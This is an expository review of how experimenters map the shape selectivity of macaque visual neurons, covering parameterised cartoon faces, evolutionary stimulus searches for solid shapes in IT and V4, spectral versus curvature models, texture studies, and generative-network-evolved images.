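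That makes 11¹⁹ possible faces, or about 6 × 10¹⁹, too many to show them all, so the experimenters changed all 19 parameters at random every 117 milliseconds. To find the effect of eye distance, for example, they took each eye distance and averaged the firing that followed all faces with that distance, whatever their other 18 values. One minute of viewing included about 513 faces, so each value of every parameter came up about 47 times. The modelling study *A mixture of sparse coding models explaining properties of face neurons* applied the same averaging to artificial face units and found that each was tuned to between one and nine parameters.

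The results from real cells were similar. Of 272 neurons, 90 per cent were tuned to at least one parameter and none to more than eight. The tuned cells averaged 2.8 parameters each. Of all the cells, 59 per cent were tuned to the ratio of the face's height to its width and 46 per cent to iris size, while only five cells were tuned to anything about the nose or mouth.

Averaging can hide interactions between features. If wide-set eyes raised a cell's firing in broad faces and lowered it equally in narrow ones, the average curve for eye distance would be flat. Freiwald and colleagues looked for such interactions in 771 pairs of parameters. Multiplying the two separate curves predicted the joint responses with an average correlation of 0.89, and adding them did almost as well. This suggests that averaging hid little in these pairs, but they included only parameters that already had significant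 curves of their own, so the test would have missed a strong interaction between two parameters with flat curves.

The rest of the face also affected how cells responded to a single parameter. In 49 cells, the experimenters varied one parameter, first with the rest of the face held constant and then with it removed. Fourteen cells lost their tuning when the rest of the face was removed. In the others, the tuning curve kept roughly the same shape but was on average 2.2 times steeper when the face was present. Tuning for eye distance therefore depends on the surrounding face, and would have looked weak or absent if measured with isolated eyes.

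Freiwald and colleagues used these results to criticise the idea of a critical feature. A face cell's critical feature would be a face with the best value of every parameter to which the cell is tuned. That face alone would not show whether the width of the nose affects the firing or the nose merely has to be present. It would also leave out the cell's weaker responses, which turned out to be especially important in this part of the brain.

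### Ramps that run off the edge

In the middle face patch, 62 per cent of the significant tuning curves peaked at −5 or +5, the two ends of the tested range. Most people would expect a peak in the middle, with weaker responses on both sides. If peaks had fallen evenly over the 11 values, only 18 per cent would have been at the ends. Two thirds of the curves with a peak at one end had their minimum at the other, and on average these rose almost in a straight line. Freiwald and colleagues called such curves ramp-shaped.

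They considered whether the fast display had created the ramps. An extreme value usually follows a less extreme one, so cells might have been responding to the size of the change. But the preceding value significantly affected the response for only seven of 514 tuned parameters. Attention also seemed an unlikely cause. Strange features might attract attention, but both ends of most ranges are equally strange, so responses should have been high at both ends rather than forming a ramp.

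If a cell's responses form a ramp across the tested range, the experimenter cannot say what the cell prefers. Suppose a cell fires at 10 spikes per second when eye distance is −5, at 20 when it is 0, and at 30 when it is +5. If the ramp continues, an eye distance of +7 would evoke 34 spikes per second. Another cell with the same three responses might level off at +5, and a third might fall silent at +6. The experimenter cannot tell these cells apart by measuring only between −5 and +5, however many times they repeat the measurements. If the responses form a hump instead, with the cell firing more at 0 than at −1 or +1 by more than noise can explain, the experimenter has found at least a local peak.

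The same difficulty arises in V4. The most concave piece in Pasupathy and Connor's set had a curvature of −0.31, but some of the fitted curves peaked below that. For one cell, the fitted preferred curvature of a neighbouring piece was −0.65. Pasupathy and Connor explained that in such cases the side of a Gaussian whose peak lay outside the tested range fitted the data best. Every Gaussian has a peak, so the fit always gives a precise number for it, but in these cases the number depends on the assumption that the response continues to follow the Gaussian outside that range.

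An obvious remedy is to widen the range, but some limits belong to the shapes themselves. The cartoon eyes already ranged from nearly touching each other to touching the edges of the face, and the most extreme faces were longer or wider than those of any living primate. Eyes any further apart would fall outside the face, and the picture would no longer belong to the family. A sharp corner is also such a limit, since no convex piece can have a curvature above 1.0 on the compressed scale. It makes no sense to ask which eye distance in a face is best beyond the limit, but a picture outside the family may still drive the cell harder.

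A cell with ramps for three parameters should respond most to a face that is extreme in all three, at a corner of the space. Only one random face in 1,331 has that combination, so it appears about once every two and a half minutes. The experimenter has to predict the cell's preferred cartoon from the separate curves and will rarely have tested it.

Freiwald and colleagues took the ramps to mean that the cells measure features. If firing rises steadily with eye distance, every rate corresponds to a distance, and 10 spikes per second is as informative as 30. On this view, the cell is best described by the direction in which its response rises and how steeply it rises, and the picture that evokes the highest rate depends mostly on the range of shapes the experimenter drew. Testing the cell beyond that range requires shapes from outside the family, which an evolutionary search can generate by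 using the neuron's responses to guide each new set.

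## How does an evolutionary search use a neuron's responses to choose the next shapes?

In an evolutionary search, the experimenter shows the monkey a batch of random shapes, and a program then alters some of them to make the next batch. The neuron's responses determine which shapes the program alters, or how much it alters them. After a few rounds, many of the shapes descend from ones the neuron responded to strongly. The experimenter still decides how to build the first shapes and which alterations to allow, but doesn't have to guess which features will matter to the neuron.

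### Adjusting pixels by feedback

Physiologists were already using responses to steer the stimulus in the 1970s. Erich Harth and Evangelia Tzanakou published ALOPEX, the method whose first users worked on the frog's visual tectum, in 1974. A computer divides the image into small spots and changes the brightness of all of them at once. In the method's usual form, the brightness xᵢ of each spot changes after every presentation by this rule:

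new xᵢ = xᵢ + γ Δxᵢ Δr + noise

Δxᵢ is the spot's most recent change in brightness, Δr is the change in firing that came with it, and γ sets the size of the steps. Suppose γ is 0.1, one spot has just become 4 units brighter, another has become 4 units darker, and firing has risen by 5 spikes per second. The rule then brightens the first spot by another 2 units and darkens the second by another 2, plus a little noise. If firing had fallen by 5, the rule would have darkened the first spot and brightened the second by the same amounts.

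A spot that has no effect on the cell changes just as much after each presentation as one that does. But its changes have no consistent relation to the firing, so they tend to cancel out over many presentations. The method thus tests all the spots at once, whereas a direct estimate of the gradient would test them one by one. However, testing them together mixes their effects, and separating those effects takes many presentations.

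Peter Földiák optimised pixels for V1 neurons in monkeys. In *Stimulus optimisation in primary visual cortex* (2001), he reported that the procedure quickly produced patterns that agreed with the cells' tuning measured by conventional tests. It worked even for complex cells, which respond to stripes of the right orientation and width almost regardless of where the bright and dark stripes fall. The simplest form of reverse correlation, an older method, fails for these cells. The experimenter averages the random images that came just before spikes, but a bright stripe and a dark stripe in the same place can both make a complex cell fire, so the average comes out grey.

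When Földiák repeated the optimisation on the same complex cell, the stripes ended up in different positions, but every pattern was a good stimulus. The exact position made almost no difference to the response, so the responses formed a ridge, and each run ended at a different point along it. An experimenter who had only one of these patterns might have reported the position of the stripes as part of what the cell preferred. An IT neuron's response could be unaffected by many more properties than a V1 cell's, and no single best image would show which ones.

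### Breeding solid shapes

Charles Connor's laboratory at Johns Hopkins University had described the outlines that drive V4 and posterior IT neurons, and wanted to do the same for solid objects further along the pathway. According to its plan, reproduced in the grant database Grantome, the researchers would generate random three-dimensional shapes and use a genetic algorithm, a search that imitates selection and mutation, to guide later shapes towards those relevant to each neuron. They would then test whether neurons encoded flat outlines, patches of surface or the skeletons of objects. *A neural code for three-dimensional object shape in macaque inferotemporal cortex* (Yamane, Carlson and colleagues, 2008) reported the first results.

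Each of their shapes began as an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, whose surface followed a grid of control points. When the program moved a control point, the nearby surface moved with it. Large random movements produced lumpy solids with ridges, points and hollows. Shading, along with slightly different images for the two eyes, made the shapes look solid. For each neuron, the experimenters first chose the most effective of seven colours by hand, and then ran the search as the article's Methods describe it:

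1. Generate 50 random shapes, show each one five times and average the responses.
2. Rank the shapes by response and divide them into ten bins of equal size.
3. Choose ancestors at random, taking the same number from each bin.
4. Alter each ancestor either locally or globally, with an equal chance of each. Make smaller alterations to shapes that evoked stronger responses.
5. Add enough new random shapes to bring the total back to 50. These make up 10 to 20 per cent of the generation.
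6. Show the new generation, pool it with all the earlier ones, rank everything again and return to step 3.

With 20 per cent new shapes throughout, the numbers work out as follows.

| | Making generation 2 | Making generation 3 | Making generation 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes tested so far | 50 | 100 | 450 |
| Shapes in each bin | 5 | 10 | 45 |
| Ancestors drawn from each bin | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Altered descendants | 40 | 40 | 40 |
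| New random shapes | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The program altered each shape by an amount inversely proportional to the neuron's response to it. For example, if one shape in the first generation evoked 40 spikes per second and another evoked 10, the program might move the weaker shape's control points by up to 20 units and the stronger shape's by up to 5. Descendants of the stronger shape would look much like it, while descendants of the weaker one could look like different objects.

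Because the search pools the generations, a good shape from the first generation can still produce descendants in the ninth, even if its earlier descendants all did badly. The new random shapes give the search other starting points if the existing families have stopped improving.

Responses were generally low in the first generation and rose over later ones, sometimes gradually and sometimes in jumps. In any one generation, only a few descendants evoked stronger responses than before, and most evoked similar or weaker ones.

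### Do stronger shapes have more descendants?

Yamane and colleagues give two conflicting descriptions of how the responses guided the search. In the Results, they write that shapes with higher responses were more likely to produce descendants. In the Methods, they write that the program took equal numbers of ancestors from bins of equal size. Under that rule, a shape in the top bin of the first generation would have an average of 0.8 descendants in the next, the same as a shape in the bottom bin.

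If the program followed the Methods exactly, the neuron's responses affected only how much each shape was altered. The search could still have drifted towards effective shapes, because their descendants would resemble them more closely than the descendants of weak shapes resembled their own parents. But progress would probably have been slow, because only four of every 40 descendants would come from the strongest tenth of the shapes, and 20 would come from the weaker half.

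The contradiction would disappear if each bin covered an equal range of firing rates, instead of holding an equal number of shapes as the Methods specify. If 30 of the first 50 shapes fell in the lowest range and only one in the highest, drawing four ancestors from each bin would give the strongest shape four descendants and each of the 30 weakest an average of 0.13. This is only a guess at how the bins were defined.

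A later experiment from the same laboratory favours the description in the Results. Srinath, Emonds and colleagues (2021), in *Early Emergence of Solid Shape Coding in Natural and Deep Network Vision*, used a similar search in V4 and cited earlier work for the method. A shape's chance of producing descendants depended on the neuron's response rate to that shape. They ran two lineages at once, each starting from 40 random shapes. The next generation of each lineage had 16 altered descendants and four new random shapes. In one lineage, the shape that evoked the strongest response among the first 40 produced two similar descendants that also drove the cell strongly.

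It remains unclear which rule the program used in 2008, and whether, or how steeply, a shape's chance of having descendants rose with the neuron's response. Anyone trying to reproduce the search would need to know this. It matters much less for Yamane and colleagues' conclusions about the neurons, because they fitted their models to the measured response to each shape, regardless of why the program had generated it.

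### Why not simply climb?

Yamane and colleagues rejected a simpler kind of search, which would alter only the best shape found so far, keep any improvement and discard everything else. They argued that a single best stimulus "cannot reveal what specific shape information is encoded by a neuron".

For example, a cell might respond most strongly to a shape with a ridge at the front, a hollow above the ridge and a tail on the left.

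| Shape | Spikes per second |
|---|---|
| Ridge, hollow and tail | 50 |
| Ridge and hollow, no tail | 49 |
| Ridge and tail, no hollow | 12 |
| Hollow and tail, no ridge | 8 |
| Ridge turned by 30 degrees, with hollow and tail | 28 |

From the first row alone, an experimenter couldn't tell the important features from the accidental ones. The other rows show that the cell responds strongly only when the ridge and the hollow appear together, that the tail hardly matters, and that the response falls gradually as the ridge turns. Most of this information comes from shapes that drove the cell poorly. For Yamane and colleagues too, shapes that were related to effective ones but drew weak responses were essential for finding where a neuron's tuning begins to fall off and where it ends.

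A climbing search also tests many shapes that fail, and the experimenter could record them, but they would lack variety. If the first successful shape had a tail, nearly all the later shapes would have one too, and the tail would be correlated with strong firing without contributing to it. Geneticists call the equivalent problem hitchhiking, in which a neutral gene spreads because it sits next to a useful one. Yamane's program reduced the problem by altering many ancestors instead of one, sometimes over their whole surface, and by adding random shapes unrelated to earlier successful ones. Starting a new lineage also helps, because its shapes are unlikely to acquire the same tail.

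An evolutionary search presents more shapes similar to those that drive the cell, while still varying what surrounds the effective parts. Sampling every kind of shape evenly would provide variety but very few strong responses. Yamane and colleagues used seven numbers to describe a small piece of surface. With only five values for each number, there are 5⁷ = 78,125 kinds of piece and about three billion ways to pair them, far more than anyone could show a neuron.

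This focus means that the search samples some shapes more than others, and the analysis has to correct for that. Suppose a search shows 60 shapes with a bulb on the left and 10 with a bulb on the right, and both kinds evoke an average of 20 spikes per second. Adding up the responses gives 1,200 for the left and 200 for the right, so the cell appears to prefer the left. Dividing each total by the number of shapes gives 20 for both. Srinath and colleagues made this correction throughout their shape space. They weighted each feature by the responses to the shapes that contained it, added up the results and divided by how often the search had sampled that feature. The averages are still unreliable in regions that the search rarely sampled, because they may rest on one or two noisy responses.

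### From a family of solids to a tuning function

To compare the evolved shapes, Yamane and colleagues divided each surface into about 240 fragments of roughly constant curvature. They described each fragment with seven numbers. Three gave its position relative to the shape's centre of mass, two gave the direction it faced, and two gave its principal curvatures, which are the greatest and least curvature across all directions along the surface.

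Both principal curvatures are positive and equal on a ball, and both are negative inside a bowl-shaped hollow. A straight ridge has high curvature across it and zero curvature along its length. A saddle has one positive and one negative curvature. The researchers compressed these values to a scale from −1 to 1, as in the V4 study of flat outlines.

Yamane and colleagues modeled each neuron by extending the curvature function for V4 from two numbers to seven. A Gaussian again scored each fragment, and only the best-scoring fragment counted. To limit the number of adjustable values, they used one tolerance for curvature, one for direction and one for position. They combined the scores from two such Gaussians in a weighted sum with an interaction term, as Brincat and Connor had done in posterior IT. They tried models with one to five Gaussians, and in the cells with two complete runs, the two-Gaussian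 models best predicted responses outside the data used for fitting.

One neuron responded to shapes with a ridge facing the viewer and an upward-facing hollow near the centre. Its interaction term was large, so it responded mainly to the two features together. To test whether the neuron depended on solid shape, the experimenters removed cues to depth. It kept responding when either shading or the difference between the two eyes' images remained, but stopped when both were removed. It also kept its preferences when the direction of the light varied over a range of 180 degrees, even though this greatly changed the pattern of light and dark across the surface. Rotating the shapes, however, disrupted its selectivity.

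Another neuron, which preferred sharp points and indentations at the upper right, behaved more like the V4 cells tuned to outlines. It fired at 54 spikes per second with all the depth cues and at 44 when only a silhouette remained. In most of the neurons tested, however, removing the depth cues greatly reduced the difference between responses to effective and ineffective shapes.

These controls used three shapes per neuron, one each from the top, middle and bottom of its response range. They are good evidence that shading patterns alone didn't cause the selectivity, but three shapes can't show how the whole tuning function changes without depth. *Neural dynamics of feedforward and feedback processing in figure-ground segregation* contrasts these results with another team's finding that IT neurons have consistent tuning for flat caricatures of solid objects, and concludes that it is unclear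 whether flat or solid shape is the primary code. Yamane and colleagues acknowledged that they had recorded more densely in the superior temporal sulcus, where earlier work had found more neurons sensitive to three-dimensional shape.

They tested 250 neurons with at least 300 shapes each, and 95 (38 per cent) yielded models that passed their statistical tests. For 79 of the 95, they tested the model by fitting it to four fifths of the shapes, predicting the responses to the remaining fifth, and repeating this until every fifth had been predicted. The other 16 had two complete runs, so the researchers could use each run to predict the other. After a correction for noise, the mean correlation between predicted and actual responses was 0.57, which corresponds to 32 per cent of the explainable variance.

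A correlation of 0.57 on shapes not used for fitting is strong evidence that surface fragments matter to these neurons. But about two thirds of the explainable variation was unexplained in the 95 successful cases, and another 155 neurons had no accepted model. Some of the 155 may have needed a more complicated model, and others may have been tuned to something the shapes didn't contain. Yamane and colleagues restricted their conclusions to the neurons "we were able to study effectively with our stimulus strategy".

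The models also supported testing a wide range of related shapes. On average, the surface regions associated with a neuron's firing covered only 23 per cent of the object, and the rest of the shape varied widely among the effective stimuli. A single best shape would have made those irrelevant parts look as important as the relevant ones. But even varied shapes couldn't separate a sharp point from the surfaces that meet to form it, so the experimenters couldn't determine whether a neuron responded to the tip or to the surfaces around it.

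### Sharp corners in V4

The laboratory returned to flat outlines with a similar strategy. *A sparse object coding scheme in area V4*, published in 2011 by Eric Carlson, Connor and colleagues, describes recordings from 165 V4 neurons. Pasupathy and Connor's 366 shapes had included no sharp concave angles, so they could not show how strongly V4 cells respond to them. To reduce such bias and explore an unlimited range of outlines, Carlson and colleagues began with random contours and used the neurons' responses to guide the later ones. The responses strongly favoured contours with tight curves, both convex and concave.

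Carlson and colleagues proposed that this preference allows V4 to represent objects with few active neurons, a scheme called sparse coding. Most of an object's outline is straight or gently curved, so a neuron tuned to a gentle curve at the upper right might fire for six objects in ten, while one tuned to a sharp corner there might fire for one in ten. A response from the corner neuron therefore narrows down the possible objects much more.

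To test the idea, they trained simulated V4 populations on the outlines of natural objects. Without pressure towards sparse activity, most of the simulated cells preferred low curvature. As the researchers increased that pressure, the preferences shifted towards tight curves until they matched the recordings. Pressure towards sparse activity could therefore explain V4's bias, though other pressures on the brain could produce the same distribution. The bias probably didn't come from the outlines alone, since Yamane's IT neurons also favoured sharp points and ridges, even though most of each solid's surface was flat or broadly curved.

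Srinath and colleagues later used evolving solids to test whether V4 neurons prefer flat shapes to solid ones. In each new generation, they took ten of the earlier shapes that had evoked the strongest responses and showed each one as a matte solid, a polished solid, a bright silhouette and a dark silhouette. Of 143 neurons, 94 (66 per cent) responded more strongly on average to the solid versions. Evolving only the solids might have favoured that result, but most neurons ranked the shapes in much the same order whether they were solid or flat, and a separate imaging experiment with a fixed set of matched shapes gave nearly the same distribution of preferences.

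### Skeletons and surfaces in IT

In 2012, Chia-Chun Hung, Carlson and Connor used an evolutionary search to compare two ways IT neurons might encode a solid. A neuron could respond to pieces of surface, as in Yamane's model, or to the medial axis, the skeleton that runs through the middle of an object's parts. A stick figure of a dog roughly shows the dog's medial axis. Theorists had long predicted that neurons would encode such skeletons, because a skeleton summarises how an object's parts fit together.

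It is hard to tell whether a neuron responds to an object's skeleton or its surface, because changing the skeleton usually changes the surface too. But doubling the thickness of a cylindrical limb halves the curvature around it without changing its skeleton, or medial axis. A neuron that depends only on the axis should respond as before, while one tuned to the original surface curvature should respond less. An experimenter can therefore tell the two apart only by testing many shapes in which thickness, bending and the arrangement of limbs vary separately.

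Hung and colleagues recorded from 111 IT neurons. Some were tuned mainly to the medial axis and others mainly to surfaces, but most responded to a combination of the two. For example, a neuron might need a limb bent in a particular way together with a particular surface elsewhere on the object. Neither theory therefore accounted for all the neurons. Yamane's models described neurons only by surface fragments, so they could not have shown this mixture even if those neurons had also been sensitive to the medial axis.

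Response-guided searches have also cast doubt on labels based on tests with familiar objects. Kalfas, Kumar and Vogels (2017), in *Shape Selectivity of Middle Superior Temporal Sulcus Body Patch Neurons*, studied a part of IT that brain imaging had shown to respond strongly to bodies. Their program selected and modified shapes according to each neuron's responses. People judged 40 per cent of the most effective shapes to be animal-like, but many neurons responded most strongly to a shape that didn't look like a body. An experimenter who had shown only photographs of bodies and other everyday objects might easily have called all of these neurons body cells.

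### Landscapes and interiors

All of these searches used objects of limited size, but scenes have shapes too. Brain-imaging studies had linked the perception of landscapes and rooms mainly to other parts of the brain. *Channels for objects and environments in macaque inferotemporal cortex* describes neuronal recordings that tested whether anterior IT is sensitive to the shape of environments as well as objects. The stimuli included large abstract surfaces resembling landscapes and interiors.

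In *A channel for 3D environmental shape in anterior inferotemporal cortex* (2014), Siavash Vaziri, Carlson, Connor and colleagues projected three-dimensional images on a large screen and evolved shapes that ranged from small closed objects to open ground and the insides of caves. Most neurons in the lower bank of the superior temporal sulcus responded more strongly to objects than to environments, while most neurons on the neighbouring surface of IT, in the upper part of TE, had the opposite preference.

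Yamane's search could not have found this difference, because each permitted alteration turned one closed solid into another and so could never produce a landscape. Yamane and colleagues had recorded from both the sulcus and the neighbouring surface, and some of the 155 neurons for which they had no accepted model may have preferred the ground or the walls of a room.

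## How much did the choice of image family decide the answer?

If the choice of image family decides what an experimenter finds, laboratories that test the same brain area with different families should describe it differently. Researchers have tested V4 neurons with silhouettes, photographs, short curved lines and patches of texture, and each kind of image has led to a different account of what the neurons respond to.

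### Outlines or stripes

Pasupathy and Connor had described V4 neurons by the curvature and position of pieces of an outline. David and colleagues instead recorded responses to a large set of natural images, and their account does without outlines altogether. It uses the fact that any picture is a sum of striped patterns, each with its own orientation, spacing, strength and phase (where its bright stripes fall). A picture's power spectrum lists the strength of each pattern and leaves out the phases. David and colleagues modelled a neuron's response as a weighted sum over bands of the spectrum:

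r = w₁P₁ + w₂P₂ + … + wₙPₙ

Pₖ is the picture's power in band k, which covers a small range of orientations and spacings. The weight wₖ is how much that power raises or lowers the response. Together, the weights form the neuron's spectral receptive field.

Judging by the fitted weights, V4 neurons respond to wider ranges of orientation and spacing than V1 neurons do, and often to two separate orientations. David and colleagues then used the weights to predict responses to gratings and curved contours. They predicted that most V1 neurons would prefer gratings with parallel stripes, while most V4 neurons would prefer bent gratings or natural images. They concluded that this kind of function was enough to describe the general mechanisms of shape selectivity in V4. Their function can take any picture as input, whereas the curvature function needs an isolated shape with a known outline and centre.

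Oleskiw, Pasupathy and Bair (2014), in *Spectral receptive fields do not explain tuning for boundary curvature in V4*, found a way to test the spectral account without fitting any weights. If a picture is turned upside down, its stripes keep their orientation, spacing and strength. In symbols, let F(u, v) be the complex number that gives the strength and phase of one striped pattern. Turning the picture by 180 degrees replaces F(u, v) with F(−u, −v), and for any real picture

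|F(−u, −v)|² = |F(u, v)|².

A neuron that depends only on the power spectrum must therefore respond equally to a shape and to the same shape rotated 180 degrees, but one tuned to a sharp point at the upper right should not, because the rotation moves the point to the lower left.

Oleskiw and colleagues ran this test on existing recordings of 109 V4 neurons from 2001. Forty-two of the shapes had been shown in eight orientations, which gave 168 pairs of a shape and its upside-down version for each neuron. Across these pairs, the correlation between responses to the two versions was 0.54 in one neuron, zero in another and −0.39 in a third.

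A positive correlation alone doesn't support the spectral account, because a neuron that responds to certain shapes at any angle would also produce one. Oleskiw and colleagues therefore compared the upside-down pairs with pairs of the same shape at other angles. One neuron had correlations of 0.46 and 0.47 for the two kinds of pair, so turning a shape upside down affected its responses about as much as turning it to other angles. The same was roughly true of 68 of the 109 neurons. Simulated neurons that followed the spectral account, with realistic noise, had much higher correlations for upside-down pairs than nearly all the real neurons. Neurons simulated from the curvature function had correlations in about the same range as the real ones.

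When Oleskiw and colleagues fitted the spectral and curvature functions to three quarters of the shapes, the spectral function fitted those shapes better, but the curvature functions better predicted responses to the remaining quarter. This is a sign of overfitting, since the spectral function had 153 adjustable weights and the larger curvature function had nine parameters. The larger curvature function predicted responses better for 77 neurons. It explained more than 40 per cent of the variance in 20 neurons, and the spectral function did not do better in any of those 20. The neurons that the spectral function described best were mostly tuned to a shape's overall orientation. In one that preferred horizontal shapes, the spectral function explained 54 per cent of the variance and the curvature function only 20 per cent.

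The silhouettes don't seem to have put the spectral account at a disadvantage, even though they came from the laboratory that had proposed the curvature account. The spectral function had an average correlation of 0.43 with responses to the silhouettes, compared with 0.32 in David and colleagues' own data. The choice of neurons is a more serious limitation, because the 2001 sample left out many that were tuned only to the orientation of a bar, which the spectral account should fit. The rotation test is strong evidence against the spectral account of curvature-tuned neurons, but we can't tell from this sample what share of V4 the spectral account describes.

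The answer depends on the function fitted to the responses as well as on the images. Mehrani and Tsotsos (2023), in *Learning a Model of Shape Selectivity in V4 Cells*, reanalyzed existing V4 recordings without assuming that a single Gaussian describes each neuron's preference. In their model, V4 neurons combine several parts of a shape from across the whole receptive field, and some parts reduce the response about as much as others increase it. The earlier curvature function used only the best-scoring piece of outline, so it could not represent a piece that lowers the response.

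### Does a curve have to stay in one place?

Nandy, Sharpee and colleagues (2013), in *The Fine Structure of Shape Tuning in Area V4*, used much smaller stimuli. They joined three short bars into a straight line, a gentle or tight curve, or a C, and rotated each to make 72 shapes. They showed these shapes at 25 places in the receptive field and single bars at 225, for a total of 3,600 combinations of stimulus and place. Each stimulus stayed on the screen for only 16 milliseconds, and the gaps between stimuli averaged the same length, so seeing every combination once took about two minutes.

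Of 93 neurons, 80 were selective for shape. Those that preferred straight or gently curved lines had similar preferences throughout the receptive field. Those that preferred tight curves usually still preferred them at other places in the field, but facing a different way. This seemed to contradict earlier reports that V4 neurons keep their shape preferences when the stimulus moves.

Those reports had mostly compared an effective shape with an ineffective one, and a neuron could pass that test even if its preferred shape changed.

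| Place in the receptive field | Curve opening upwards | Curve opening left | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 30 | 22 | 5 |
| Upper left | 14 | 25 | 4 |

An experimenter who chose the best and worst shapes at the centre would compare the upward curve with the straight line. The curve evokes more spikes per second at both places, so the preference appears stable. The change in favourite shape shows up only in the middle column. Nandy and colleagues found the same in real neurons, where the best and worst shapes kept their order while the overall pattern of preferences varied.

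They also tried to predict the responses to curves from the responses to single bars, using a weighted average of the bars that made up each curve. This explained a median of 25 per cent of the variance. One neuron responded best to horizontal bars in the middle of a small region and to oppositely tilted bars on either side, so its responses to bars predicted its preference for a curve. Another neuron preferred tight curves near the edge of its receptive field, mainly because bending the shape brought its ends inside the field. A map of this neuron's sensitivity at each position, without orientation, had a correlation of 0.66 with its responses, compared with 0.22 for orientation alone. An experimenter using only curves might have called both neurons curvature detectors.

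Pasupathy, El-Shamayleh and Popovkina (2018), in *Visual Shape and Object Perception*, argue that findings of limited position tolerance may result from how experimenters test it. They describe the response to shape s at position p as f(s) × g(p), so position changes how strongly the neuron responds but not the ranking of shapes. Such a neuron can look inconsistent if part of the test falls outside its receptive field, or if the experimenter doesn't know which property the neuron responds to. For example, a neuron that responds only to red might prefer a different photograph at each position, depending on where each one's red patch falls.

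This is a good objection to tests with arbitrary photographs, but it applies less to Nandy and colleagues' experiment. They analysed only places where the neuron responded significantly, varied curvature and orientation systematically, and found the data equally reliable for neurons preferring straight lines and those preferring curves. The stimuli still differed. Pasupathy and colleagues define position relative to the centre of an object, and three joined bars are a fragment of an outline, whereas the silhouettes were whole objects that filled much of the receptive field. One example neuron tested with 48 whole shapes kept nearly the same preferences at four positions, with correlations above 0.9.

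The two groups disagree about larger shapes. Nandy and colleagues expected tolerance to extend over only about a third of the receptive field even for these, while Pasupathy and colleagues expect it throughout. Showing fragments and complete outlines to the same neurons, at the same closely spaced positions, would test this directly.

### Shapes and textures in the same neurons

Silhouettes have plain interiors, so they can't show whether a neuron responds to the pattern on an object's surface. In 2015, Gouhei Okazawa, Satohiro Tajima and Hidehiko Komatsu studied V4 with textures, using a response-guided search like Yamane's. They could predict the responses without reference to objects or outlines, from a limited number of image statistics such as how often stripes of different sizes or orientations occur together.

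Kim, Bair and Pasupathy (2019), in *Neural Coding for Shape and Texture in Macaque Area V4*, showed both image families, 225 silhouettes and 168 texture patches, to the same 101 neurons. All the images had the same average brightness, apart from some extra versions of the plain disc. They searched for receptive fields with gratings as well as shapes to avoid favouring one kind of neuron.

One neuron fired at up to 32 spikes per second for a silhouette, but no texture evoked more than a fifth of that. In a survey that used only textures, it would have looked almost unresponsive. After accounting for the larger number of silhouettes, 52 neurons in the sample responded significantly more to their best silhouette than to their best small texture patch, and 19 did the reverse. Many neurons were sensitive to both shape and texture, and they didn't fall into two separate groups.

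Kim and colleagues then tested whether HMAX, the computer model of the ventral pathway, could predict responses to one image family when fitted to the other. The table gives the median correlations between predicted and actual responses.

| Images used to fit the model | Silhouettes | Textures |
|---|---|---|
| Silhouettes only | 0.61 | 0.02 |
| Textures only | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| Both | 0.56 | 0.10 |

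A model that predicted responses to new silhouettes well was thus useless for textures. Part of the problem was the model, since it predicted responses to new textures poorly even after being fitted to other textures. But the results still show that accurate predictions within one image family are little evidence that a model will work on another.

For 43 neurons, Kim and colleagues also showed ten textures inside three different outlines. Preferences for shape and texture were largely independent, so a neuron's preferred outline tended to stay the same whatever texture filled it. Across the neurons sensitive to both, selectivity for texture appeared about 30 milliseconds later than for shape. For these neurons, the curvature and texture accounts don't conflict, because they describe different dimensions of the same response. The curvature account also held up in the broader sample of 101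 neurons, where its predictions had a correlation above 0.6 with the responses to silhouettes for 42 neurons.

Textures are another reason not to rely on the power spectrum alone. *Emergence of a contrast-invariant representation of naturalistic texture in macaque visual cortex* compares responses to naturalistic textures with responses to noise with a matching spectrum. The difference between the average responses, divided by their spread, was −0.07 in V1, 0.15 in V2 and 0.50 in V4. If responses depended only on the spectrum, there would be little difference in any of these areas.

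Electrode placement can also affect which account looks right. *Processing of visual statistics of naturalistic videos in macaque visual areas* describes two-photon imaging, in which a microscope records the activity of many neighbouring neurons. Some V4 sites had far more neurons tuned to the spectrum, while others had more tuned to the distribution of brightness or to correlations between parts of the image. *Curvature-processing domains in primate V4* reports that some patches of V4 neurons are tuned to orientation and others to curves. Two laboratories recording a few millimetres apart could therefore have reached different conclusions even with identical stimuli.

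### Letting a network draw the images

By the late 2010s, experimenters could search a much wider family by using an image-generating network, which turns a list of numbers into a picture. In a preprint from January 2019, Ponce, Xiao and colleagues, in *Evolving super stimuli for real neurons using deep generative networks*, used a generator that takes 4,096 numbers, called a code, and produces a colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels. They combined it with an evolutionary search in IT:

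1. Start with 40 codes that produce random grey textures.
2. Show each picture for a tenth of a second and count the neuron's spikes.
3. Keep the codes of the ten most effective pictures unchanged.
4. Make 30 new codes by choosing parents according to their responses, mixing their numbers and adding random changes.
5. Show the new set of 40 and repeat.

A run lasted one to three hours and up to 250 generations. Ten codes carried over from each generation to the next, so 250 generations tested up to 7,510 different pictures, roughly fifteen times as many as a typical run of Yamane's experiment. In four of the monkeys, permanently implanted electrodes let the experimenters return to a site on another day.

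The search favoured the strongest responses much more than Yamane's did. Only the previous generation could produce offspring, and its best codes always survived. This finds a powerful stimulus efficiently, but it makes irrelevant features more likely to survive alongside the ones that drive the neuron.

Ponce and colleagues ran 35 searches on single neurons and small groups of neurons in five monkeys. The response to the synthetic pictures changed significantly in 33 of the searches, and in almost all of those it increased. The average gain for each monkey ranged from 25.5 to 81.4 spikes per second. These gains are measured from the start of the search, so they don't show how much more strongly the neurons responded to the synthetic pictures than to natural images.

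For that comparison, the experimenters later showed one neuron the best picture from each of 210 generations along with 2,550 natural images. The late synthetic pictures were by far the most effective. During the search itself, this neuron's response to the evolving pictures rose by 51.5 spikes per second, even though its response to a fixed set of natural images and line drawings fell by 15.5, probably through adaptation. Evolved pictures often beat the best natural ones at other sites too, but for two of the monkeys the published comparison included only 108 natural and drawn images, a much easier standard than 2,550.

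Three searches with the same neuron on different days ended with similar pictures. Each had a brown object with a smaller, round, pinkish-brown region on top, and several small dark spots within that region. The shared features are unlikely to be accidents of one search. The differences might reflect noise, different routes through the image space, or features that didn't affect the neuron's response.

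Five of the ten natural images that drove this neuron most showed a monkey's head and torso. The result agrees with earlier findings that some IT neurons respond strongly to faces and bodies, even though the search started with textures and nobody chose a category. But most of the implanted electrodes were in areas that preferred faces, so it isn't surprising that many of the pictures looked like parts of animals.

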